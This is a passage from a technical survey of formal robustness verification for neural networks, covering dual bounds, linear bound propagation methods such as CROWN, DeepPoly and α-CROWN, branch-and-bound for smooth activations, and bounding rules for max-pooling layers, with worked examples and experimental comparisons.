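g approaches the second number without reaching it. With μ = λ = 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, g gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never equals it, so g has no maximum. Verification requires only an upper bound, however, and 1 is the smallest valid one. A program that evaluated g only at l, 0 and u would incorrectly return 0.

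The dual method does not require h to be continuous, but Meyer's bounding method needs activations with a bounded derivative, which rules out step functions. Other verifiers had to add the sign function as a special case. For example, Marabou, which searches over the linear pieces of a network, could not handle sign constraints until *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) extended it.

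An easy subproblem doesn't guarantee a tight bound, though. If a ReLU's input lies between −0.001 and 0.001, its output varies by at most 0.001. A sign unit can output −1 or 1 on the same interval, and the convex hull of its graph also includes every value in between at y = 0. The layer-wise relaxation therefore remains loose for sign units with inputs near zero, however small the perturbation is.

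### Experiments on sigmoid and tanh networks

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the dual method mainly on smooth activations, because its best bound for ReLU networks equals that of Ehlers's linear program. They trained sigmoid and tanh networks of several sizes on MNIST and compared the dual method's bounds with those from the semidefinite method in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). They used an attack to find lower bounds on the true error.

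The semidefinite method covers networks with one hidden layer. Changing every pixel by at most ε changes a score difference by at most ε times the largest sum of absolute partial derivatives anywhere in the box. To bound that sum, Raghunathan and colleagues let each hidden unit's slope take any value possible for its activation, from 0 to 1/4 for a sigmoid. The resulting problem is still hard, so they relax it to a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix. The program depends only on the weights, so they solve it once for each pair of classes and reuse the answer for every image.

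This reuse saves computation but doesn't account for how the network behaves near a particular image. If a sigmoid's input lies between 4 and 5 for every allowed perturbation, its slope never exceeds 0.018, but the semidefinite method allows slopes up to 0.25, about 14 times as much. The dual method computes separate boxes for each image, so it can take advantage of the flat parts of the curve.

For perturbations of up to two of a pixel's 255 brightness steps (ε of about 0.008), the dual method's upper bounds on the error nearly matched the lower bounds from the attack. The semidefinite method gave useful bounds only for the smallest network, with 20 hidden units. In another experiment, an adversary could divide a fixed perturbation budget between two images of digits, and the verifier had to bound how far the sum of the predicted digits could be from the true sum. On an adversarially trained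 sigmoid network with two hidden layers, the dual method's bounds were again close to what the attack achieved.

The smooth-activation comparison favoured the dual method because Raghunathan and colleagues designed their bound for training, and none of the networks compared had been trained to make it tight. On a network trained with their bound, they could guarantee an error of at most 35% at ε = 0.1, more than ten times the radius at which the dual method was nearly tight. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that methods which include the bound in training get stronger results at large radii. The experiments therefore show only that the dual method was better for checking networks against small perturbations when the networks had not been trained to be verifiable.

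Since then, verifiers have added branch and bound for smooth activations. Splitting helps less here than for ReLU, where one split at zero removes all the looseness, because a sigmoid is still curved on both sides of any split. The verifier also has to choose where to split it. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, which computes good splitting points in advance and stores them in a lookup table. This takes between 49 and 112 seconds per feedforward network. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN.

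They tested it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255, after removing the images a basic linear-bound method could already verify and those an attack could break. The next table shows how many of 100 remaining images α,β-CROWN verified on networks with four layers of 100 units.

| Activation | Without splitting | With GenBaB |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 60 |
| GELU | 44 | 82 |

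Most of the gain for sine came from a better rule for choosing which unit to split. Splitting verified 9 images with an older rule adapted from ReLU networks and 56 with the new rule. Adding the lookup table brought the total to 60. Larger networks remain difficult to verify. With 500 units per layer, GenBaB verified 24 images for sigmoid and 22 for sine.

The same paper gives evidence that some results from an earlier study using Marabou were unsound. The study reported 96 of 100 images as verified on a sigmoid network for MNIST with nine layers of 100 units. An attack found counterexamples for 8 of the 100, so at most 92 could be robust, and at least 4 of the reported proofs appear to be wrong.

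## Linear bounds on activation functions

Most current verifiers enclose each activation function between two straight lines, one below its graph and one above it, instead of solving the layer subproblem exactly at every unit. They then substitute these lines backwards through the network until only the input remains. The result is an affine function of the input that bounds the output, and its maximum over a box has a closed form. This method is usually called linear bound propagation. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced one of its best-known versions, CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), and Singh and colleagues published another, DeepPoly, in 2019.

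### The lines for a ReLU

If a ReLU's input z is never negative, the ReLU is the identity, and if z is never positive, it is zero. In both cases the two lines coincide with the graph. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the lines are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The best upper line is the chord joining the two ends of the graph, because every other valid upper line is at least as high throughout the interval. The slope α of the lower line has to be chosen, because α = 0 is exact for negative inputs and α = 1 for positive ones.

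The backward pass works as described earlier for auto_LiRPA. For an upper bound, it replaces each hidden value with its upper line if the value's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative.

Each pair of lines depends on l and u, so the verifier must first compute these bounds by running the same pass for the input of every hidden unit. For m layers of n units, Zhang and colleagues give a total running time of O(m²n³). Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the running time by about four, and doubling the width multiplies it by about eight. CROWN still handled networks with over 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

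### The backward pass on the worked example

In the earlier example, f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1, both ReLUs have a coefficient of 1. The upper bound therefore uses both chords, 1 + z₁/2 and 1 + z₂/2, which gives f(x) ≤ 3 by the same proof as before.

The lower bound uses the two adjustable lines:

f(x) ≥ α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂).

The minimum of the right-hand side over the box is −2 times the larger of α₁ and α₂. With both slopes at 0, the bound is 0, which is the true minimum of f. The bound is −1 when both slopes are 1/2 and −2 when both are 1.

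CROWN uses the common rule of setting α to 1 when u is larger than |l| and to 0 when |l| is larger, which leaves the smaller area between the line and the graph. Here both intervals run from −2 to 2, so the two areas are equal, and CROWN breaks the tie with α = 1, the worst choice for this bound. The rule uses only the unit's own interval, so it can't account for how the rest of the network uses the unit's output.

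The rule still improved on Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the lower line the same slope as the chord. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 units, Zhang and colleagues raised the average perturbation they could certify from 0.00134 to 0.00169 per pixel, or 26%. The computation took about 17 seconds per image instead of 9.

### What a layer must now provide

The backward pass's coefficients, with their signs reversed, are one choice of multipliers. Salman and colleagues give the general rule that multipliers pass through the transposed weight matrix at an affine layer. At an activation, each multiplier is multiplied by the slope of the line in use.

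The intercepts of the lines correspond to the subproblems. For a given slope s, the lowest valid upper line sy + b has

b = the maximum of h(y) − sy for y between l and u.

This is the layer subproblem for one unit with μ = −s and λ = −1. The chord of slope 1/2 has intercept 1, which is the maximum of ReLU(z) − z/2.

Linear bound propagation therefore needs less from a layer than the dual method does. The dual method needs an efficient solution for whatever multipliers the search produces. Here the verifier needs only one line above the graph and one below it on each interval, provided it can find them quickly and they are valid. (Max-pooling and softmax have outputs that depend on several inputs, so they need planes instead of lines.)

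A line above a graph is also above the graph's convex hull, so no choice of lines on these intervals can give a tighter bound than the layer-wise relaxation, whose maximum in the example is 3.

### Tangent search for sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid is convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. On an interval to the right of zero, the chord lies below the graph and any tangent lies above it. To the left of zero, the chord is the upper bound and a tangent is the lower bound. An interval that contains zero is harder to bound. Between −2 and 2, for example, the chord crosses the graph, so it can't serve as either bound.

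For such an interval, CROWN's upper line starts at the left end of the graph and touches the curve at a point d ≥ 0 further right. The slope of the line must equal the slope of the curve there:

(σ(d) − σ(l))/(d − l) = σ′(d).

When a sigmoid's input interval [l, u] contains zero, CROWN's upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at a point d to the right of zero. The equation for d has no closed-form solution, so CROWN finds d by binary search. If d is beyond u, CROWN instead uses the chord joining the two ends of the curve, which is a valid upper bound in that case. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve at a point to the left of zero. For inputs between −2 and 2, d is about 0.917, the upper line is roughly 0.204z + 0.527, and the lower line is roughly 0.204z + 0.473.

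The previous section's closed form for the sigmoid doesn't help here, because it gives the best intercept for a known slope, and CROWN has to find the slope as well.

The search must also end at a point whose tangent is a valid upper line. In this example, the tangent at 0.9 is not valid, because at z = −2 its value is 0.115, below the sigmoid's 0.119. The tangent at 1 is valid, as is the tangent at any other point between d and u. A program can therefore use the tangent at the right-hand end of its final search interval.

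The search takes little time. On a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 units, Zhang and colleagues needed 49 seconds per image for ReLU and 60 for tanh.

DeepPoly avoids the search. If the interval contains zero, both lines have the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u. The upper line goes through the right end of the curve, and the lower line through the left end. These lines are valid because the sigmoid's slope rises until zero and then falls, so it is smallest at one of the endpoints. The curve therefore drops at least as fast as the upper line as z decreases from u. Between −2 and 2, the smallest slope is 0.105 and the lines are roughly 0.105z + 0.671 and 0.105z + 0.329.

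CROWN doesn't always verify more images than DeepPoly, even though its lines are only 0.055 apart and DeepPoly's are 0.342 apart. Shi and colleagues compared the two on eight MNIST networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, taking DeepPoly's figures from an earlier paper. CROWN verified more images on six of the networks, and DeepPoly verified more on the other two, which both use tanh.

### Closer lines can give a worse bound

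An example from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, explains how this can happen. Their small network has two sigmoid units, and the quantity that must stay positive simplifies to

7σ(x₁ − x₂) − σ(x₁ + x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1.

The true minimum is 0.334, at x = (−1, 1), so the property holds. The lines with endpoint slopes give a lower bound of 0.164, which proves it. The closer lines from the tangent search give −0.075, which doesn't. (These values use unrounded lines, so they differ slightly from the published ones.)

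At the worst input, the first sigmoid receives −2 and has a coefficient of 7. The endpoint line is exact at −2, but the tangent-search line is 0.055 too low, and multiplying by 7 gives a loss of 0.38. The tangent-search line is much better at the second sigmoid's input of 0, but that sigmoid has a coefficient of only −1.

Combining the two methods gives the best bound, 0.307, with the endpoint line for the first sigmoid and the tangent-search line for the second. This is the optimum of the layer-wise relaxation, because the relaxed network can output 0.307 at (−1, 1). A rule that chooses each line using only that unit's interval cannot produce this combination, because both units have the same interval.

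Zhang, Wu and colleagues also compared, on 20 networks, three tools with different rules for S-shaped functions. VeriNet, which minimises the area between line and curve, certified the largest average perturbation on 13 of the networks, and DeepCert did so on the other seven. The two tools' results mostly differed by one or two per cent.

The NeWise tool uses tangents at the endpoints when these are valid. In the best case, it certified perturbations 122% larger on convolutional networks. NeWise's lines are provably the best possible if all the network's weights are non-negative. That guarantee has limited value because every output of such a network rises with every input, so interval bound propagation already gives each output's exact range.

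### Tuned slopes

A verifier can also search for good slopes. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this for ReLU networks, using a method now known as α-CROWN. The bound is differentiable with respect to each slope α, so the verifier can compute gradients as in ordinary training. After each step, it clips the slopes to the range [0, 1].

A small change to the worked example shows the effect. The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a maximum of 2, at (1, 1). An upper bound needs the chord for the first ReLU and the adjustable line for the second:

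1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 − α(x₁ − x₂).

With α = 1, the value CROWN uses here, the maximum over the box is 3. Gradient descent lowers α until this bound reaches 2, which it equals for every α from 0 to 1/2.

For fixed intervals on the hidden units, the best slopes give the same bound as Ehlers's linear program. But α-CROWN can get a tighter bound than a linear program built on the initial intervals. The intervals in later layers depend on the slopes in earlier ones, so tuning the slopes can shrink the intervals and tighten the relaxation. A linear program has to keep the intervals fixed, because treating them as unknowns would make the problem nonlinear. Within branch and bound, verifiers usually reuse the initial intervals too. Recomputing them would mean bounding every hidden unit, and Zhou and colleagues point out that hidden units outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude.

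Xu and colleagues tested the method inside branch and bound on CIFAR-10, checking one wrong class per image with a time limit of an hour. On the easiest problems, a verifier using linear programs averaged 522 seconds and 585 branches. Theirs averaged 12 seconds despite needing 2,589 branches, because it spent about 5 milliseconds on each branch instead of 0.9 seconds. On the deepest network, the share of problems that ran out of time fell from 54% to 1.6%.

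Part of this gain came from hardware, because the linear programs could not use the GPU. On the same network, a rival method that used the GPU took 16 seconds on the easiest problems and was slightly faster on the hardest ones, but it was almost three times slower on the deepest network.

Xu and colleagues also prove that branch and bound with these linear bounds alone is incomplete, even after it has split every ReLU. Suppose a network has one input x between −2 and 2, and its output ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x) must never exceed zero. One branch covers the case where x is negative and x − 1 is not. No input satisfies both conditions, but the backward pass replaces the first ReLU with x − 1 and the second with zero, then maximises x − 1 over the original interval. The maximum is 1, so the branch stays open. When the number of open branches passes a threshold, Xu and colleagues therefore switch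 to a linear-programming solver, which can detect the contradiction.

For S-shaped functions, the verifier can tune the point where a tangent touches the curve. The next table gives the full results of Shi and colleagues' MNIST comparison, as the number of images verified out of the first 100 test images. The "tuned" column is α,β-CROWN without branching. The last column counts the images on which a PGD attack failed, which is the most any sound verifier could verify.

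| Network | ε | DeepPoly | CROWN | Tuned | GenBaB | PGD failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 6 × 100 | 0.015 | 30 | 53 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 0.012 | 43 | 63 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid, 9 × 100 | 0.015 | 38 | 49 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 0.014 | 30 | 65 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 0.006 | 38 | 18 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh, 6 × 200 | 0.002 | 39 | 24 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
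| Tanh, 9 × 100 | 0.006 | 18 | 44 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| Tanh, convolutional | 0.005 | 16 | 55 | 69 | 75 | 98 |

Across the eight networks, tuning raised CROWN's total from 371 to 553, and branching added only another 32. The tuned bounds also beat DeepPoly on every network, so tuning the lines matters much more than choosing between CROWN's and DeepPoly's fixed rules.

### Lines for arbitrary activations

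Someone has to derive bounding lines for each new activation and prove them sound. A verifier can avoid this by treating SiLU as the product of y and σ(y), but the resulting lines are loose. For y between −1.5 and 5.5, Paulsen and Wang give auto_LiRPA's lower line as −0.15y − 0.495, which slopes downwards although SiLU rises over most of the interval. At y = 5.5, this line is almost 7 below the curve. The line 1.063y − 0.370 is also a valid lower bound and is about 2.5 higher on average.

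Paulsen and Wang's tool, LinSyn, bounds the function as a whole. It first uses a small linear program to find an upper line that stays above the sampled points while enclosing as little area as possible, and it finds the lower line in a similar way. It then does the shifting and checking described in the previous section. The same procedure works for functions of several inputs, such as the products inside an LSTM (a type of recurrent network).

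LinSyn can replace auto_LiRPA's rules for an activation without other changes to the verifier. Paulsen and Wang report that this often made the final output bounds two to five times tighter. On LSTMs, LinSyn matched or beat lines experts derived by hand, in comparable time. But it chooses each unit's lines separately, by area, so it has the same weakness as the fixed rules for the sigmoid.

### GenBaB: splitting smooth activations

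The area between the lines measures how loose the bounds on a smooth activation remain after a split. For a sigmoid between −2 and 2, the area between CROWN's lines is 0.218. Splitting the interval at zero and choosing the best lines on each half reduces the total area to 0.163. For a ReLU on the same interval, the same split reduces the area from 4 to zero.

Splitting this sigmoid at 1.2 leaves an area of 0.151, less than splitting at the midpoint does. GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, fills its lookup table by trying many splitting points for each interval and keeping the one that leaves the smallest area. For functions of one input, the table covers intervals between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01 and takes up 4 megabytes.

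GenBaB also has to choose which unit to split. Computing the new bound for every candidate would take too long, so it estimates the bound instead. During the first backward pass, it stores linear bounds on each hidden unit in terms of the network's input. To assess splitting a unit, it recomputes only the lines directly after that unit, then substitutes the stored bounds to get a bound in terms of the input. The older rule for ReLU networks discards the remaining linear terms instead of following them back to the input, so its estimates are less accurate.

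The CIFAR-10 results in the previous section used adversarially trained networks, a limit of 300 seconds per image and a single GPU from 2017. The benefit of splitting varies with perturbation size. On the GELU network with four layers of 100 units, splitting raised the count from 39 to 65 at ε = 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 at 8/255. On the sine network, it raised the count from 2 to 22 at 8/255.

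In the MNIST table, splitting did not improve the results for two networks. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds for these networks were too loose for splitting to help, possibly because the networks had not been trained to be robust.

They also tested LSTMs and vision transformers, which contain products of hidden values as well as activations. On two CIFAR-10 LSTMs, the gains were small, from 16 to 20 images and from 9 to 14, out of 100. The gains on four vision transformers look much larger:

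| Vision transformer | No splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB | PGD failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Nearly all of this improvement comes from splitting the ReLUs, which earlier verifiers could already do. Splitting the other nonlinearities added one or two images per network.

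The most practical test was a benchmark in which a network produces an operating plan for electric power plants and the verifier checks whether the plan satisfies nonlinear physical constraints. An attack found a counterexample to one of the 23 properties, and GenBaB proved the other 22. The verifier proved 21 when it split only on ReLUs and 16 when it did not split at all.

A verifier can also choose a split by looking at why the current bound failed. The final affine function reaches its maximum at a corner of the input box, which the verifier can find from the signs of the coefficients. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) runs the real network on this input. If the output violates the property, the input is a counterexample. If not, the method splits a ReLU whose line is far from its true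 value at that input, favoring units that strongly affect the bound.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with one ReLU whose input ranges from −2 to 18 and another whose input ranges from −4 to 4. If the inputs at the corner are 8 and 0, the first chord is 1 too high and the second is 2 too high. If both units have the same weight in the output, the narrower one is the better choice. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they report smaller search trees and shorter running times than with established rules.

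### Feedback systems

Verifiers can also use linear bounds for functions outside the network. In a neural feedback system, a network controls a physical system such as an aircraft. At each time step, the network computes an action from the system's state, and the equations of motion determine the next state. To prove that the system avoids a dangerous region, a verifier must bound both the network and the equations over many steps.

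*Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a way to do this with linear bound propagation. The method first encloses each nonlinear function in the equations of motion between two surfaces made of flat pieces, whose corners lie above the points of a grid. For any chosen slopes, it then finds the highest plane below the lower surface and the lowest plane above the upper one. Finding each plane's intercept is again a layer subproblem. Because the surfaces are flat between grid points, the optimum is always at a grid point, so checking the grid points gives the exact answer. The planes also bound the function between grid points, because the surfaces already do.

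The verifier can tune the slopes, as α-CROWN does. It can also split the range of a coordinate of the physical state and fit tighter planes on each part, or split a unit in the controller. All the time steps form one computation graph, which preserves the dependence of each state on earlier ones. Bounding each step separately would lose that dependence. The paper proves the bounds are sound and reports significant improvements over existing tools. The method is practical only for functions of a few variables, because a grid with 20 values per coordinate has 400 points for two variables and 64 million for six.

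## Max-pooling

Each output of a max-pooling layer is the largest entry in one window of the input, so the layer isn't component-wise. But if the windows don't overlap, the layer subproblem splits into one small problem per window, each of which can be solved quickly and exactly.

Interval bounds are even simpler to compute. Raising an entry never lowers the maximum, so the output's exact lower bound is the largest lower bound in the window, and its exact upper bound is the largest upper bound.

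### The subproblem for one window

Let y hold the k entries of a window, with each yᵢ between lᵢ and uᵢ. The window has one output, so λ is a single number, while μ has k entries. The problem is to

maximise μᵀy − λ·max(y), subject to l ≤ y ≤ u.

If λ is zero or negative, the second term is |λ| times the largest entry, which equals the largest of |λ|y₁, …, |λ|yₖ. The verifier can therefore treat each entry in turn as the largest. For entry i, it maximises μᵀy + |λ|yᵢ, a linear function, by setting each entry to its upper or lower bound according to the sign of its coefficient. The answer is the largest of the k results. The verifier doesn't have to check that yᵢ is the largest entry, because if it isn't, the expression is at most the true value at that point and can't make the answer too high.

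Although the function is convex in this case, the verifier needs only k cases, not all 2ᵏ corners of the box.

If λ is positive, a large maximum lowers the objective. Suppose no entry may exceed a cap t, which must be at least the largest lower bound. Each entry with a positive μᵢ then goes as high as it can, to the smaller of uᵢ and t, and every other entry goes to lᵢ. The total is

φ(t) = (sum of μᵢ·min(uᵢ, t) over positive μᵢ) + (sum of μᵢlᵢ over the rest) − λt.

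This function is concave and piecewise linear in t. Its slope is the sum of the positive μᵢ whose uᵢ is above t, minus λ, so it changes only at the upper bounds. The verifier sorts the upper bounds, starts at the largest lower bound, and raises t until the slope is no longer positive.

For example, let y₁ lie between 0 and 2, y₂ between 1 and 3, and μ = (0.5, 0.5).

- With λ = 1, t starts at 1. The slope there is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the verifier stops at once, and the maximum is φ(1) = 0.
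- With λ = −1, letting y₁ supply the maximum gives 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, and letting y₂ supply it gives 0.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 3 = 5.5. The maximum is 5.5.

Dvijotham and colleagues use a different method in the appendix to the 2018 dual paper. For each i, they assume that yᵢ is the largest entry, optimise the other entries for a given yᵢ, and find the best yᵢ by binary search. Their last displayed formula contains −(μᵢ − λ)yᵢ where the sign should be positive, presumably another misprint. A program that used the formula as printed would return 0.5 instead of 5.5 for λ = −1, which is unsound.

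The same formula lets yᵢ fall below another entry's lower bound, where it can't be the largest. This can only raise the result, which is safe but makes the bound somewhat looser. With the sign corrected, the formula gives 0.5 instead of 0 for λ = 1.

### Windows that share entries

Some networks move a 3-by-3 window two pixels at a time, so neighbouring windows overlap. The subproblem then no longer splits into a separate problem for each window, and in general it is NP-hard.

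To see why, take any graph and give the layer one input between 0 and 1 for each node, and one two-entry window for each edge. Set every μ to −1 and every λ to −2. The subproblem is to maximise

−(sum of all inputs) + 2 × (sum over edges of the larger of the two end values).

This function is convex, so it reaches its maximum at some corner of the box, where every input is 0 or 1. A node is chosen if its input is 1. Each chosen node subtracts 1 from the function's value, and each edge with at least one chosen end adds 2. If an edge has no chosen end, choosing one of its ends subtracts 1 and adds at least 2, so an optimal choice touches every edge. Solving the subproblem therefore means finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge. This is the minimum vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard, so a layer with arbitrary overlapping windows isn't simple unless P = NP.

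This argument doesn't establish how hard the problem is for real pooling layers, which slide a single window shape over a regular grid. The problem is easy, for example, when the windows overlap only along one row and every λ is negative. A program can then work along the row from one end, keeping the best total so far for each combination of bounds that the last few entries could take.

A verifier can also avoid the overlap between windows by first applying an affine layer that copies each input once for every window that uses it. This layer and the pooling layer are both simple, but the bound gets looser because the copies can take different values.

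The smallest example is a triangle. Covering its three edges takes two nodes, so the true maximum is 3 × 2 − 2 = 4. Each input belongs to two windows, and the multipliers can split its cost of 1 evenly between the two copies. Each window then has to maximise

2·max(a, b) − (a + b)/2,

which reaches 1.5 when exactly one of its entries is 1. The three windows together give a bound of 4.5. In a triangle, no assignment of 0s and 1s puts exactly one 1 on every edge, but separate copies don't have to agree.

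No other multipliers do better. When every input is 1/2, the convex hull of each window's graph allows an output of 1, because (1/2, 1/2) is halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the maximum is 1 at both. The relaxed total is then −1.5 + 6 = 4.5.

### Linear bounds for the maximum

Verifiers that pass linear bounds backwards need one plane above the maximum and one below it. Several groups have proposed upper planes that look quite different, but nearly all of them come from one formula. Choose a level t no lower than any of the window's lower bounds. The maximum can exceed t by no more than the total amount by which the separate entries exceed it:

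max(y) ≤ t + ReLU(y₁ − t) + … + ReLU(yₖ − t).

Replacing each ReLU with its chord gives

max(y) ≤ t + the sum over i of ReLU(uᵢ − t)·(yᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) proves this plane valid for a narrower range of t. Its method, CNN-Abs, uses up to three levels at once. CNN-Cert calculates a level from all the bounds in the window, and DeepPoly sets t to the largest upper bound, which makes the plane constant.

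Two other methods come from an overlapping group of researchers. *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) introduced Ti-Lin, which sorts all the upper and lower bounds in descending order and uses the third value as the level, unless one entry is certain to be the maximum. MaxLin, from *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), uses the second-largest upper bound.

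The next table shows the bounds these methods give for the window from the earlier example, where y₁ is between 0 and 2 and y₂ is between 1 and 3. The last three columns give the value of each bound at the lowest corner, the centre and the highest corner of the box.

| Method | Level t | Upper bound | At (0, 1) | At (1, 2) | At (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | | | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ehlers | | y₁ + y₂ | 1 | 3 | 5 |
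| Ti-Lin | 1 | y₁/2 + y₂ | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| CNN-Cert | 1.5 | 0.75 + y₁/4 + 3y₂/4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| MaxLin | 2 | 1.5 + y₂/2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| DeepPoly | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| CNN-Abs | 1 and 2 | the lower of Ti-Lin's and MaxLin's | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |

Planes with low levels are accurate when all the entries are small, and those with high levels when all are large. Ehlers's plane isn't in the family, but it is never below the plane with the lowest allowed level. CNN-Abs has the tightest bound at every point, and for two entries it is the exact upper side of the convex hull. But it needs a linear-programming solver, because a backward pass can substitute only one plane at a time.

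With more entries, the hull has more sides than CNN-Abs includes. For example, when four entries have lower bounds of 0 and upper bounds of 4, 3, 2 and 1, CNN-Abs uses the levels 0, 1 and 3. At the point (0.8, 0.6, 1.8, 0), its bound is 2.9, while the plane with level 2 gives 2.6. Ti-Lin uses this level-2 plane, and adding it would tighten a linear program for 2-by-2 windows.

The lower side is simpler, because every entry is a lower bound on the maximum, and so is any weighted average of the entries. DeepPoly uses the entry with the largest lower bound, while Ti-Lin and MaxLin use the entry with the highest midpoint. In the example, all three use y₂, while CNN-Cert uses the weighted average y₁/4 + 3y₂/4. Ehlers's program and CNN-Abs require the output to be at least as large as every entry, which gives the exact lower side of the hull.

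### What "tightest" means for a plane

Xiao, Bai and colleagues describe Ti-Lin's plane as the tightest possible for a single max-pooling unit, meaning that it encloses the least volume above the graph. A plane's average height over a box equals its height at the centre, so the tightest plane is the valid one that is lowest at the centre.

Any valid plane has a height of at least (p + q)/2 at the centre of the box, where p is the largest upper bound and q the second largest. At a corner where the entry with upper bound p is at its highest and the entry with upper bound q is at its lowest, the maximum is at least p. At the opposite corner, it is at least q. A valid plane must be at least as high as the maximum at both corners, and its height at the centre is the average of its heights there. Ti-Lin's plane has exactly the height (p + q)/2 at the centre, but so does MaxLin's, as the value of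 2.5 in the table illustrates.

Xiao, Ma and colleagues argue that MaxLin is better because it encloses the least volume over a ReLU layer and the following pooling layer combined. However, a ReLU's chord maps the midpoint of its input interval to the midpoint of its output interval, so this criterion also depends only on the height at the centre. Their proof halves a plane's height as if it had no constant term, but the conclusion about MaxLin is correct. The two upper planes tie by this measure, although the paper's random trials gave MaxLin a smaller volume.

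MaxLin's more convincing advantage is that its plane never rises above the window's largest upper bound. Ti-Lin's plane reaches 4 in the example, where the output can't exceed 3. As with the sigmoid, the best plane depends on where the rest of the network pushes the entries, which a volume doesn't measure. The bound is valid for every allowed t, so a verifier could tune t by gradient descent, as α-CROWN tunes the slopes of its ReLU lines.

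### Rewriting the maximum with ReLUs

A verifier that supports only affine layers and ReLUs can still handle max-pooling, because

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

For a 2-by-2 window, it applies this formula three times. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) uses a variant to run networks with max-pooling on Reluplex, an early solver that had no support for such layers:

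max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − l) + l, where l is the lower bound of b.

The second ReLU is always on. It only carries b to the next step, so that the network keeps alternating between affine layers and ReLUs.

The rewritten network computes exactly the same function, but its relaxation is looser. In the two-entry example, y₂ − y₁ lies between −1 and 3, so the ReLU's chord gives

max(y₁, y₂) ≤ y₁ + 3(y₂ − y₁ + 1)/4 = 0.75 + y₁/4 + 3y₂/4.

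CNN-Cert gives the same plane here and for any two entries with overlapping intervals. At (2, 3) the plane allows an output of 3.5, although interval bounds already limit the output to 3. The bound loosens as the number of entries grows. For four entries between 0 and 1, comparing them one after another gives a bound of 1.875 when all four equal 1. Comparing them in two pairs and then comparing the two maxima gives 2. The verifier can correct this particular fault by also enforcing the interval bounds.

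Rewriting has one advantage over all the planes in the table: the verifier can bound the difference b − a directly. Suppose a = x and b = x + 0.5, with x between 0 and 1. The intervals for a and b overlap, so any method that uses only these intervals must allow for either entry being larger. A backward pass on b − a shows that it is always 0.5, so the maximum is exactly b. Neighbouring entries in a pooling window depend on many of the same pixels, so bounding their difference directly could help in practice.

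*CAPM* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends Kolter and Wong's dual method to max-pooling by comparing the entries in each window one after another. Bounding every difference with its own backward pass would take too long, so *CAPM* subtracts the interval bounds of the two values instead, which can give looser bounds. With K entries per window, the running time is at most proportional to K times that of the original method.

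### Searching over the winners

Exact methods can split a max-pooling unit into cases according to which entry wins. A mixed-integer program, which combines linear constraints with variables that must be whole numbers, does this with a switch δᵢ for every entry. Exactly one switch is 1, and the constraints in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* are

- output ≥ yᵢ for every i
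- output ≤ yᵢ + (p − lᵢ)(1 − δᵢ) for every i, where p is again the largest upper bound

When δᵢ is 1, the output must equal yᵢ. The other upper constraints then have no effect, because their right-hand sides are at least p.

Solvers first let the switches take fractional values, and the encoding is weak at that stage. At the centre of the two-entry example, it allows an output of 2.8, while the better planes allow 2.5.

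Treating the max-pooling unit directly also leaves fewer cases than encoding it with ReLUs. Any of the four entries in a 2-by-2 window can be the maximum, but the three ReLUs that encode the window have eight combinations of states, some of which differ only in which of two non-maximal entries is larger. Ehlers designed his 2017 solver partly to handle max-pooling without adding many more ReLUs.

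### Experiments

Many early papers derived rules for max-pooling without testing them. Bai and colleagues list the 2018 dual paper, DeepPoly and auto_LiRPA among the works that analysed max-pooling but ran their experiments on networks without it.

CNN-Abs combines its planes with a way of shrinking the network. It takes a late convolutional or pooling layer, cuts the connections into it, and lets its values vary within precomputed bounds. It can then remove all the units that no longer affect the output. If the property holds for this smaller network, it holds for the original. If the solver finds a counterexample that doesn't violate the property on the original network, CNN-Abs restores some connections and tries again.

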